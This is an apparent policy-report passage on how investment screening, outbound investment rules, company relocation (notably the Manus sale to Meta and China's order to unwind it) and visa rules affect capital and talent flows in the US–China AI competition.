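DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors in a second round in October. Technology companies supplied 41.9%, state capital 27% and venture funds 26.5%, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. The investors included the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). For a developer short of good chips, a shareholder that makes them may be more useful than any introduction an American fund could offer.

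DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised $23 billion, more than double PitchBook's total for all Chinese AI venture investment in 2025. At the H100's retail price of $44,000, that would buy about 527,000 chips, equal to over a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimate was in China at the end of 2025. DeepSeek can't find that many for sale, so a smaller budget would hardly slow it. The sum is still small by American standards, since Anthropic spends as much on compute and infrastructure in about seven months.

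Moonshot is a better test, because it has relied on venture funding from the start. PitchBook records a $1 billion round in February 2024 that valued the company at $2.5 billion, so investors got 40% of it. In January 2026, after a year under the American rule, it raised $700 million at a $10 billion valuation and sold only 7%. By the spring it was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. A company short of capital would have had to sell shares more cheaply.

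In September, Moonshot was considering a Hong Kong listing of up to $5 billion, with Goldman Sachs and Bank of America among its banks. The US outbound investment rule has restricted private investment since January 2025, so *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the case when it concludes that Washington had restricted China's access to chips but not to capital. Its conclusion does describe stock market listings well.

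Both companies are famous, which helps them raise money. An outbound rule is more likely to hurt unknown start-ups, which leave little record if they never get started. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, or 68%, while later-stage investment fell by about 44%. Supporters of the rule would predict this pattern, because American funds were most active at the early stages. But investors everywhere tend to avoid young companies in a downturn, which could also explain it.

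### Comparing exposed and unexposed companies

None of these counts isolates the effect of the American rule. That requires comparing companies the rule affects with similar ones it doesn't, before and after it began.

PitchBook's figures allow a crude comparison of AI, one of the rule's main targets, with the rest of Chinese venture investment. AI's share of the total rose from 11.7% in 2023 to 19.6% in 2025. Over those two years, AI investment rose 35%, while the figures imply that all other investment fell 27%, from about $59 billion to $43 billion. But there was also a worldwide AI boom in those years, and AI investment might have risen still more without the rule.

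A company-level study would be more convincing. Researchers could take Chinese AI companies that had an American backer before the August 2023 order and match them with companies of similar age and size that had only Chinese backers. Suppose the first group raised $40 million each on average before the rule and $36 million afterwards, while the second went from $20 million to $24 million. The exposed companies then raised 10% less and the others 20% more, so the estimated loss is 25%:

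1 − (0.9 / 1.2) = 0.25

The best period for such a study runs from January 2025 to April 2026, after the American rule took effect and before Beijing's instructions complicated the comparison. Even then, if Chinese investors moved money from unexposed companies to exposed ones, the rule would seem to affect its targets less, while companies it didn't cover would be hurt. A company that raises less money isn't necessarily slower, so researchers would also need to track its hiring and the quality of its models, especially if it was limited by chips rather than money.

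### Lawyers' evidence on permitted deals

After the rule's first six months, Sidley, a law firm that advises investors, reported that many investors were reluctant to make even deals that only require notifying Treasury. Some disliked the paperwork or feared questions about who their own investors were. Others worried that Treasury might later decide the deal was banned.

The wording of the rule added to investors' caution. An AI system intended for mass surveillance can fall into either the banned or the notifiable category, and Treasury has said that the surveillance doesn't have to be for a government. Sidley asks whether an online shop that builds profiles of its users would count. The Chinese company has little reason to help settle such questions because the penalties fall on the American investor.

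Skadden, by contrast, expected the changes in the COINS Act to have no major impact on investment flows. It thought Treasury would write them into rules much like the existing ones. Both firms could be right, since investors who had already left in 2025 would have little more to withdraw. In October 2026 Treasury went further than Skadden had expected and proposed to ban investment in every Chinese AI developer.

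Sidley's evidence is biased, because investors who ignore the rule don't ask lawyers about it. Treasury received roughly 100 notices in 21 months, or about 57 a year, which matches the yearly average of American deals in Chinese AI that CSET counted from 2015 to 2021. This doesn't show that investment held steady, because notices also cover chips and quantum technology and leave out any deals that the rule prevented.

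## Screening foreign investors in domestic AI companies

Investors can learn from a company as well as share knowledge with it, and inbound investment screening exists largely to stop foreign investors from learning this way. Qiu measured the effect for American investors in *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers*. After a US venture firm first invested in a foreign start-up, US entities became 18% more likely to cite the patents the start-up already held, while citations from other countries didn't change. A foreign shareholder in an American AI company could learn in the same way. It might also gain access to personal data, or press the company to build what the shareholder's government wants.

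### What the American committee can review

President Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975, when Americans were worried about Japanese purchases of technology firms. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Defense, State, Justice and Commerce Departments. Until 2018 it could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. That year, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended its authority to minority stakes, including venture capital (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025, *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*).

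CFIUS can review a minority stake only if the company works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, and the investor gets certain rights. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, those rights are access to "material nonpublic technical information", a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in important decisions. CFIUS can therefore review a 1% stake in such a company if it comes with an observer's place, but not a 9% stake with no special rights.

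Technical information counts as material and nonpublic if it is unpublished and someone would need it to design, make or test a critical technology. In an example from the rules, reproduced in FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information*, a company tells its investor when it finishes a prototype but gives no details, which doesn't count as access. An AI chip designer's circuit layouts would qualify, but its sales figures would not. The test is less clear for language models, because the definition of critical technology depends mainly on export control lists, and those lists may not cover unpublished training methods.

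Foreigners can also invest through an American venture fund as passive limited partners. The eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* exempts such an investor, even one with a seat on the fund's advisory committee, if an American general partner runs the fund and the investor has no control over it and no access to technical information. According to Cleary Trade Watch, CFIUS can still treat the fund itself as foreign if a foreign partner controls it, or if several foreign partners have an arrangement to act together.

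The exemption lets American start-ups keep raising money from foreign pension funds and other passive investors. It also leaves a gap, because a general partner who knows a company's technical plans can describe them to a foreign limited partner in private conversation.

### A review from filing to decision

Suppose a Shenzhen electronics group offers $30 million for 5% of a Californian start-up that designs AI chips, and asks for a board observer seat. Because the start-up would need a licence to send its designs to China, they have to file with CFIUS before closing. Most other filings are voluntary. But CFIUS's power to review a deal that nobody filed never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out, so many investors file anyway.

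The companies can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS has 30 days to assess, or a full notice. In 2025 CFIUS asked for a full notice in response to 26% of declarations, up from 15% a year earlier, according to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. A Chinese buyer of chip technology would probably save time by starting with a full notice.

According to its report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS has 45 days to review a notice and can take another 45 to investigate. If it thinks the deal threatens national security and no conditions would help, it can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. The whole process can take 105 days.

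About 55% of notices to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) went on to an investigation in 2025, and companies withdrew and refiled 25% of them, compared with 18% in 2023, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Refiling restarts the clock, so one refiling can extend the wait to 195 days. Lapses in government funding also stopped the clock for more than 120 days in 2025. A start-up with six months of cash may run out of money while it waits.

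CFIUS can approve the purchase on conditions. It could make the Shenzhen group give up its observer seat, require the start-up to keep its designs from the group's staff, and appoint an outside monitor. An approved deal is normally safe from further review unless a party seriously breaches the conditions. Fines can reach the greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the investor's stake, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The president can block a deal or force the investor to sell.

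Case-by-case review lets the United States accept foreign money while withholding the technology, but officials have to judge every deal and check that both sides keep their promises. The outbound rule instead bans or permits whole classes of deals.

### Chinese investment after 2018

Chinese venture capital was flowing into American technology at a record rate in 2018, according to BusinessDay. That April, the chipmaker SMIC and a $15 billion Chinese state chip fund joined a $30 million round for Nantero, a Massachusetts start-up. CFIUS could not review such minority investments until the reform.

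Chinese investors then pulled back, but the law wasn't the only possible reason, because Beijing had been tightening its limits on money leaving the country since late 2016. A study by Fiona Paine, which Paine and colleagues summarise, compares American industries that the 2018 law targeted with those it didn't. Beijing's limits should have reduced Chinese investment in both groups, so the difference between them measures the law's effect. Chinese venture firms backed about 39% fewer start-ups in the targeted industries than in the others.

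The 39% estimate could be too high if Chinese funds moved money from targeted industries to untargeted ones, because the comparison would count the shift twice. It could be too low because Beijing's 2017 guidance encouraged investment in high technology and discouraged purchases of foreign property, hotels and film studios, which would hide some of the law's effect. The estimate also measures a fall relative to untargeted industries, and total Chinese investment may have dropped further.

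*Selective Scrutiny*, a study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their purchases of American companies after the reform, while buyers from allied countries were relatively unaffected.

Chinese investors filed more notices in 2025 than investors from any other country, though not for the most separate deals, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The difference is probably due to investors filing more than once for the same deal. Chinese investors made only five of roughly 140 declarations, which suit the deals that worry officials least.

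### Gulf money in American frontier developers

While Chinese investors withdrew, Gulf states became major backers of American AI. The most prominent Gulf investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm founded with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) (卜, *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*). MGX holds shares in three competing American developers. The table combines dates from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) with Varghese's account in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026).

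| 2026 | Developer | Total raised from all investors | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20 billion | Participant |
| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | Co-leader |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | Co-leader |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | Participant |

MGX also bought shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. Its stake is small in percentage terms. Investors bought about 8% of the company in the February round, at a $380 billion valuation, and about 7% in the May round, at $965 billion. MGX shared both rounds with other investors, and even buying all of both would have given it less than 15%.

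The size of a stake matters because a foreign investor must file with CFIUS when it acquires at least 25% of a sensitive American business and a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor. MGX's purchases are well below 25%, though a filing can also be required if the company's technology is export-controlled. Outsiders can't tell whether CFIUS reviewed any of these purchases, because the law makes even the existence of a filing confidential.

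Investing in these companies gives little formal power over them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Amazon and Google were to own a combined 28.4% of Anthropic after its listing, in shares that generally carry no votes, while a company for the founders was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial arm.

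Informal influence is harder to rule out, and it depends on how badly a developer needs more money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With that much left, it can afford to refuse an investor's request. OpenAI was negotiating in October to raise a further $30 billion from MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026).

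### Chips in exchange for investment

The UAE's ability to build frontier models depends less on its shares in American AI companies than on the access to chips it negotiated alongside its investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The White House said that in return the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

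At about 2.5 H100s each, those chips equal some 87,000 H100s, more than twice the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months.

Critics of the bargain argue that it creates a new frontier power. Chips on Emirati soil are subject to Emirati law, and a future government could seize them or rent them to Chinese companies. Abu Dhabi also has partners outside the United States. MGX plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French developer Mistral, which will get priority access.

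Supporters reply that the UAE would have spent its money somewhere, and that the deals keep it on American hardware and away from Huawei. American companies are to operate much of the campus, and Washington can refuse further shipments if the UAE breaks the terms. The G42 case supports their argument, because the company gave up Chinese equipment to get American technology.

So far the evidence favours the supporters, because Abu Dhabi has mostly paid to use American AI. In November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements there, covering matters such as government permits and Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). An agency that processes permits with an OpenAI model doesn't learn how to train one. But Washington loses leverage with every chip it delivers, since it can rarely take one back. Making each shipment conditional on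 who operates and rents the chips would protect American interests better than limiting MGX's shareholding.

### Screening in Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires investors to notify the government of certain purchases in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. The duty generally applies when an investor's stake passes 25% of the shares or votes. Ministers can also call in smaller stakes for review if they bring material influence, usually within five years of the deal. An investor with a 5% stake and access to a company's technical secrets would clearly fall under CFIUS's jurisdiction but might never have to notify the British government.

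EU member states make their own decisions on foreign investments. The 2019 framework lets them share information and allows the European Commission to give non-binding opinions. Germany, one of the stricter members, lowered its screening threshold for several high-technology sectors to 20% in 2021. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to make screening compulsory in every member state, with AI among the areas covered. National governments will still make the final decisions, so the same investor may face different conditions in Paris and Berlin.

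### Whether screening starves start-ups

Venture investors often say that start-ups need foreign money because domestic investors won't fund everything worth funding. Kateeva, founded by scientists trained at MIT, built printers used to make advanced screens. American venture firms backed it at first but were losing interest in businesses that needed expensive factories. In 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL. A 2019 debt deal gave Chinese investors more control, senior engineers left, and key manufacturing and intellectual property seem to have moved to China.

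Supporters and opponents of investment screening can both cite Kateeva. Chinese money kept the company going when Americans wouldn't fund it, but it probably also led the United States to lose the technology.

Paine's figures suggest that screening reduced more than Chinese investment. The number of start-ups that got venture funding fell 10% in the targeted industries. Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in those industries, so a 39% fall in their activity would directly explain a drop of only about 4%. Much of the rest seems to come from American firms that used to invest alongside them, which cut their investment in US start-ups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. Start-ups with Chinese backers also found it harder to raise their next round. Some of the 10% drop may reflect investors moving to untargeted industries, which would be a smaller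 loss to the country.

Defenders of screening answer that start-ups don't bear the security harm from what their investors learn, so they will accept money that the country would be better off refusing. Akcigit and others found that after corporate investments in US start-ups between 1976 and 2015, patenting in the start-up's field rose in the investor's home country. The rise was two to three times the average when the investor was Chinese. Paine also found that after the reform, Chinese biotechnology start-ups fell further behind American ones with the same Chinese backers.

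Whether that benefit outweighs the cost depends on how much leaked knowledge harms security, which nobody knows. In the model by Akcigit and colleagues, higher barriers to foreign corporate investors can be worthwhile if the security cost equals 2.3% of GDP, or about $700 billion in a $30 trillion economy. That percentage is based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence. With more modest security costs, lowering the barriers is better in the model.

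Screening is least likely to hurt developers of large AI models. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Ya Libnan, so a promising American laboratory can probably replace a Chinese investor. Start-ups that make chips, memory or robots need costly equipment before they have customers, as Kateeva did, and may find American investors less willing. A Chinese shareholder could also learn more from them, because China is further behind in AI chips than in models. The industries where screening protects the most are therefore also the ones it harms most. Conditional approval suits these companies better than a ban, provided CFIUS decides before their money runs out.

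## Handling companies that move to a third country

Investment rules work only if officials can tell which country a company belongs to. A start-up can change much of the evidence of its nationality within months by registering elsewhere, moving its managers and transferring some of its staff. If the move succeeds, American funds can invest in it again, and its researchers can work abroad without applying for American visas. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, calls offshore restructuring common among Chinese technology start-ups. Manus is the best-documented example.

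### How a Chinese company becomes Singaporean

Foreign investors in a Chinese start-up usually buy shares in a parent company in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) describes the usual chain from that parent through other offshore companies to an operating subsidiary in China. Where needed, the parent holds control through contracts instead of shares.

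A company with a Cayman parent can still fall under Part 850, the current American outbound investment rule. If its managers work in Beijing, its headquarters is still in China. Some founders therefore move the headquarters to Singapore, where a local company signs the customer contracts and owns the code.

Developers are harder to move, and a company may leave them in China. Suppose a start-up with a Singapore headquarters employs 60 engineers in Hangzhou at $80,000 a year each, or $4.8 million. It spends another $6 million on 20 staff in Singapore and on rented servers, and all its customers are outside China. Three-quarters of its people work in China, but they account for only 44% of its costs, below the 50% at which Part 850 would treat the parent as Chinese. If Chinese shareholders also own less than half, an American fund can invest, even though most of the people who benefit from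 its advice are in Hangzhou.

### Manus from Beijing to Meta

Xiao Hong's company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, dates from April 2022. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, cites a Wall Street Journal report that engineers there developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company with almost the same name was set up around 2023. Press reports also mention a Cayman parent, but Chambers could not verify it.

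Manus launched in March 2025 as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as browsing the web and writing reports. In April the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. Part 850 had taken effect that January, and Treasury began reviewing the investment.

In July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

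After the move, Treasury struggled to justify its review. Manus's product probably made this harder, because Part 850 relies partly on training compute and Manus doesn't train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other software builds on. It runs on models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Huxiu's *Manus的生存悖论* (2026).

On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed a price, but press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. If those estimates and press reports of a $500 million valuation in April are right, Benchmark's round bought about 15% of Manus, a stake worth about $300 million eight months later.

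Meta said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. The sale would therefore have served American policy better than Treasury's review could, by putting a Chinese-founded team under American ownership.

### The order to undo the sale

On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that in March, officials summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing for questioning and then barred them from leaving China.

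The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, prohibited Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus on April 27 and told the parties to withdraw the deal. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes the announcement as a single line. The announcement gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal.

The NDRC acted under China's security review of foreign investment, a counterpart to CFIUS. A foreign buyer must file before taking control of a Chinese company in a sensitive field such as key technologies. Control can mean owning a majority of the shares or being able to materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in all, and officials can extend the last stage. They can approve a deal, approve it with conditions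 or prohibit it.

Chambers explains how officials could have treated Meta's purchase of a Singaporean company as a foreign investment in China. The Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the order prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company. Officials could therefore treat the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter. The NDRC has not published its reasoning, so this explanation is a reconstruction.

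### What the parties could reverse

Meta had closed its purchase of Manus in December and integrated the company's operations before China ordered the deal unwound, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

Ownership was the easiest part of the deal to reverse. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Tencent and the Chinese venture firms HSG and ZhenFund planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), a later report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, cited a person close to the deal who said that Chinese investors had bought the shares back, that Meta had recovered its money, and that Manus's earlier investors had already received their returns from the original sale. Undoing the deal therefore didn't take back the profits of those who had backed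 the company before it moved.

Meta cut off Manus's access to its computer systems while the buyers were still arranging the purchase. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems at the start of June and told its own employees to move their projects off Manus. By then the two companies had worked together for five months, including a month after the order. In August, Manus told users that it would delete some data created since December 29 and gave them until August 23 to save copies.

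Know-how can't be returned when a deal is unwound. Manus can take back its code and Meta can delete its copies, though outsiders would struggle to confirm that none remain. But Meta's engineers keep whatever they learned about how Manus plans tasks and divides work among models, and Manus's engineers keep what they learned at Meta. Meta has since released its own agent app, Muse. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Meta stepped up its own agent work after the deal fell apart, but this doesn't show that Meta used Manus's methods.

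The company didn't fully return to China either. It resumed independent operations around the start of September under its original founders. On October 8 it announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and the venture firm IDG. The round valued the company at $4 billion including the new money, or about $3.5 billion without it. If Chinese investors paid $2 billion for Meta's shares, those shares had gained about 75% on paper within months.

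Lianhe Zaobao reported that Xiao and Ji could travel again and that the company's overseas headquarters was still in Singapore. All 17 jobs the company advertised that day were in Beijing. So the order produced a mostly Chinese-owned company with a Singapore office and a growing staff in China.

### How far each government could reach

American and Chinese officials were using different evidence to decide where Manus belonged.

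| Evidence | Early 2025 | December 2025 | Part 850 | Chinese security review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Beijing and Singapore | Singapore | Counts | Doesn't settle the matter |
| Headquarters | China | Singapore | Counts | Doesn't settle the matter |
| Staff | Mostly in China | Singapore, Tokyo, San Francisco | Count mainly through their cost | Count |
| Place where the technology began | China | China | Doesn't count | Counts |
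| Owners | Founders and venture investors | Meta | Count if Chinese owners hold half | Count if a foreigner gains control |

The Chinese test is harder to escape because a company can change its registration and headquarters but not where its engineers wrote the first version of its product. It is also less predictable, and Chambers acknowledges that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough. The American test is clearer and easier to plan around. Treasury's proposed replacement for it would narrow the difference by also counting control by contract.

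The two governments also had power over different people. If Treasury had found a violation, it could have ordered Benchmark to sell its shares, but it had no authority over Xiao or over engineers in Singapore. Beijing probably had the most leverage over the founders, who had obeyed the summons. It could also count on Chinese investors with businesses in China to arrange the purchase. If the founders had refused to travel, the NDRC would have had much more trouble enforcing the order against two foreign companies.

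The United States would do better to judge whether a company is Chinese by where most of its developers work now and who can direct them. Treating every company with Chinese origins as Chinese, as Beijing does, would cut off American money from teams that really do leave, including ones the United States would like to attract. Under the better test, the hypothetical company with engineers in Hangzhou would be Chinese, while Manus in December 2025 might not have been. Payroll records would make this fairly easy to check, although a company could disguise some employees as contractors.

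### Why other companies may fare differently

Manus is a poor guide to companies that develop their own models. It could move by transferring about a hundred people and some software, whereas a model developer also needs a large supply of chips. Moving might make those chips easier to get. The November 2026 US rule on rented chips applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, so a developer with a Singapore headquarters and a Cayman parent could argue that the rule doesn't cover it. BIS may disagree, but a company seeking compute has a reason to try.

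The sale was also unusually visible because one of the largest American technology companies bought all of a famous start-up. A small company that sells a 10% stake to an American fund may never attract the NDRC's attention. Manus was also lucky that Chinese investors were eager to fund AI when it needed a buyer. A less fashionable company could have failed while its owners argued about how to separate it from an acquirer.

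No public count of relocated Chinese AI companies seems to exist, so it is unclear whether Manus is typical. Counting them would be difficult because a start-up that registers offshore on its first day never appears to move, and others can move without announcing it. A useful count would track where a company's developers work over time, using job advertisements, patents or employees' public profiles. Chinese regulators have treated StepFun's and Momenta's offshore parents differently, which shows only that offshore registration is common enough for them to handle case by case.

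### China's new rules on taking a company abroad

China's April order relied on a law governing foreign investment in China. New rules cover the earlier steps, when founders move a company out of the country. The timing suggests the Manus case was at most one cause of Beijing's wider policy, though The Next Web calls it the origin. Premier Li Qiang signed the main regulation on May 5, eight days after the order. In Xinhua's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026), officials traced the regulation to Communist Party decisions on managing outbound investment, which predate Meta's purchase.

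**The State Council's regulation** took effect on July 1, 2026. Lawyers had given the manoeuvre a name, the "Singapore wash", and Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) explains how the regulation reaches it:

- Founders who put technology, data or other assets into an offshore company are making an outbound investment, even if they act as individuals.
- Restricted technology needs approval to leave China, and sending engineers abroad or training foreign staff can count as an export of it.
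- Officials can review a later sale of the offshore company if it might affect national security.

Mayer Brown (2026) argues that founders who hold foreign passports may still come under the regulation if they have to spend time in China to run a business there. Haynes Boone's *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* says that a company also needs to consider the rules when it sells or reorganises an overseas business it bought before they existed. Morrison Foerster considers it an open question whether officials will reopen deals that have already closed.

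The fines would deter little. They reach 1% of the investment, or $20 million on a $2 billion deal, and about $14,800 for a responsible individual, while a founder who owned 28% of a company sold for $2 billion would collect $560 million. Officials can also confiscate illegal gains, order the sale of shares and ban a company from investing abroad for up to three years. Those powers matter more than the fines, as does the risk that the buyer may have to give up a company it has already paid for.

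The NDRC's measures, which replaced its 2017 rules, took effect on December 1, 2026. They cover individual residents as well as companies and improve the reporting of large overseas reinvestments, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). Investments in conflict zones or in fields such as weapons development need the NDRC's approval, while most others only need to be filed. The NDRC handles filings for projects of $300 million or more and for all investments by central state-owned companies, and provincial offices handle the rest, according to Global Times' *China's revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026). A young AI company would usually fall far below $300 million, so the first official to see its plans to move might be a provincial clerk with no reason to recognise valuable software.

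Beijing says the measures protect Chinese investors. Caixin's *China's Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026) reported the NDRC's argument that some countries discriminate against Chinese companies by demanding data or forcing them to sell shares. Global Times, a state newspaper, rejected claims in Western media that China is building an "economic fortress". *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, describes the State Council's regulation as giving the state enormous power over outbound investors of every kind. Both descriptions can be true, since a rule can protect a company from foreign governments and also stop it from leaving. China's outbound investment rose from $158.3 billion in 2017 to $213.6 billion in 2025, so Beijing is hardly trying to stop outbound investment in general.

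The draft export controls of October 2026 would settle which AI technologies need permission to be exported. The existing catalogue is narrow. Chambers notes that its entry on speech recognition and AI interfaces covers only technology designed for Chinese and minority languages, so it is unclear whether Manus needed a licence to take its software to Singapore. The draft adds 23 technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters.

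AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but would not cover letting foreigners use it through a website, app or API. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

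Under these exemptions, a Chinese developer can sell to foreign customers from servers at home, which removes one reason to relocate. A team can also publish its code and then continue the work abroad, though its competitors would get the code too.

Suppose the founders of a Shenzhen start-up decide in January 2027 to move its unpublished agent software and 15 engineers to Singapore, and then to sell 10% of the new company to an American fund. They would have to file the investment, probably with the provincial office, register the software if it is on the draft list, and check whether the engineers' move also counts as an export. Officials could review the whole arrangement for security. Even if the founders met all these requirements, the American fund would probably have to refuse under Treasury's proposed rule, because Chinese citizens would direct a company that develops an AI system.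 European and Gulf investors would face only the Chinese rules.

### What founders and investors report

*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reported that some founders gave up plans to move after the Manus order. Chinese technology workers spoke of "a new red line", according to The Next Web, citing the Washington Post. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a Chinese commentary, argued that the order did not forbid AI companies from going abroad. Manus's case partly supports that reading, since the company still sells to foreign customers and kept its Singapore office.

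The main change for buyers is in what they check before a purchase. Morgan Lewis advises them to find out whether a company's technology originated in China and whether its move abroad had clearance. Without clearance, Chinese officials might later restrict how the buyer uses the technology, and the next buyer would find the same problem and pay less. A lower expected sale price makes relocation less attractive even to founders officials never contact.

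The evidence on founders consists of interviews and lawyers' advice, which can't show how many moves the rules have prevented. The rules may also prompt moves that go unrecorded. A founder who expects to need foreign money now has a reason to leave before writing any code in China, because a company that begins abroad has no Chinese technology for officials to trace. If the most ambitious founders do that, Beijing will keep more of its existing companies but lose some future ones.

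## Deciding who may enter, study and work

A founder who moves a company from Beijing to Singapore needs no American visas for its engineers. But foreigners who want to do AI research in the United States need the government's permission at several points in their careers, and it can refuse each time. Whether a refusal hurts China or the United States more depends on where researchers work after they are admitted.

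### From a student visa to a job

Many Chinese AI researchers first come to the United States for a graduate degree, on an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa. In June 2020 President Trump suspended entry on these visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers who have, or once had, ties to an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Undergraduates are exempt. The State Department doesn't publish a list of the organisations, so applicants infer it from refusals and usually name the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with long ties to the arms industry, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

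The proclamation has no expiry date. In November 2026 Damien Ma, who leads research at Carnegie China, urged Washington to revoke it, arguing that American progress depends heavily on Chinese researchers, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese account of his Washington Post article. The proclamation covers only F and J visas, so it can keep a Beihang graduate out of a university laboratory, which publishes most of its work, but doesn't stop a company from sponsoring the same person for a work visa.

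The second Trump administration has gone further and begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Chinese enrolment in the US peaked at 372,000 in 2019. Figures in Simon's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026) imply that it had fallen to about 266,000 by 2024–25, including roughly 63,000 students in mathematics or computer science.

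Foreign graduates can work for a year on their student visa, and those in science and engineering can add two more. Most then need an H-1B, a visa for jobs that require a specialised degree. Companies can get 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, of which 20,000 are reserved for people with American advanced degrees. When too many apply, a lottery decides who gets one. Universities are exempt from the cap. Researchers with a strong record can apply for an O-1, which has no cap and is meant for people of extraordinary ability.

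### Two fees for H-1B workers

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers coming from abroad. The administration presented the fee as a way to keep foreigners from taking American jobs, according to the Associated Press' *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas* (2026), not as a way to protect technology.

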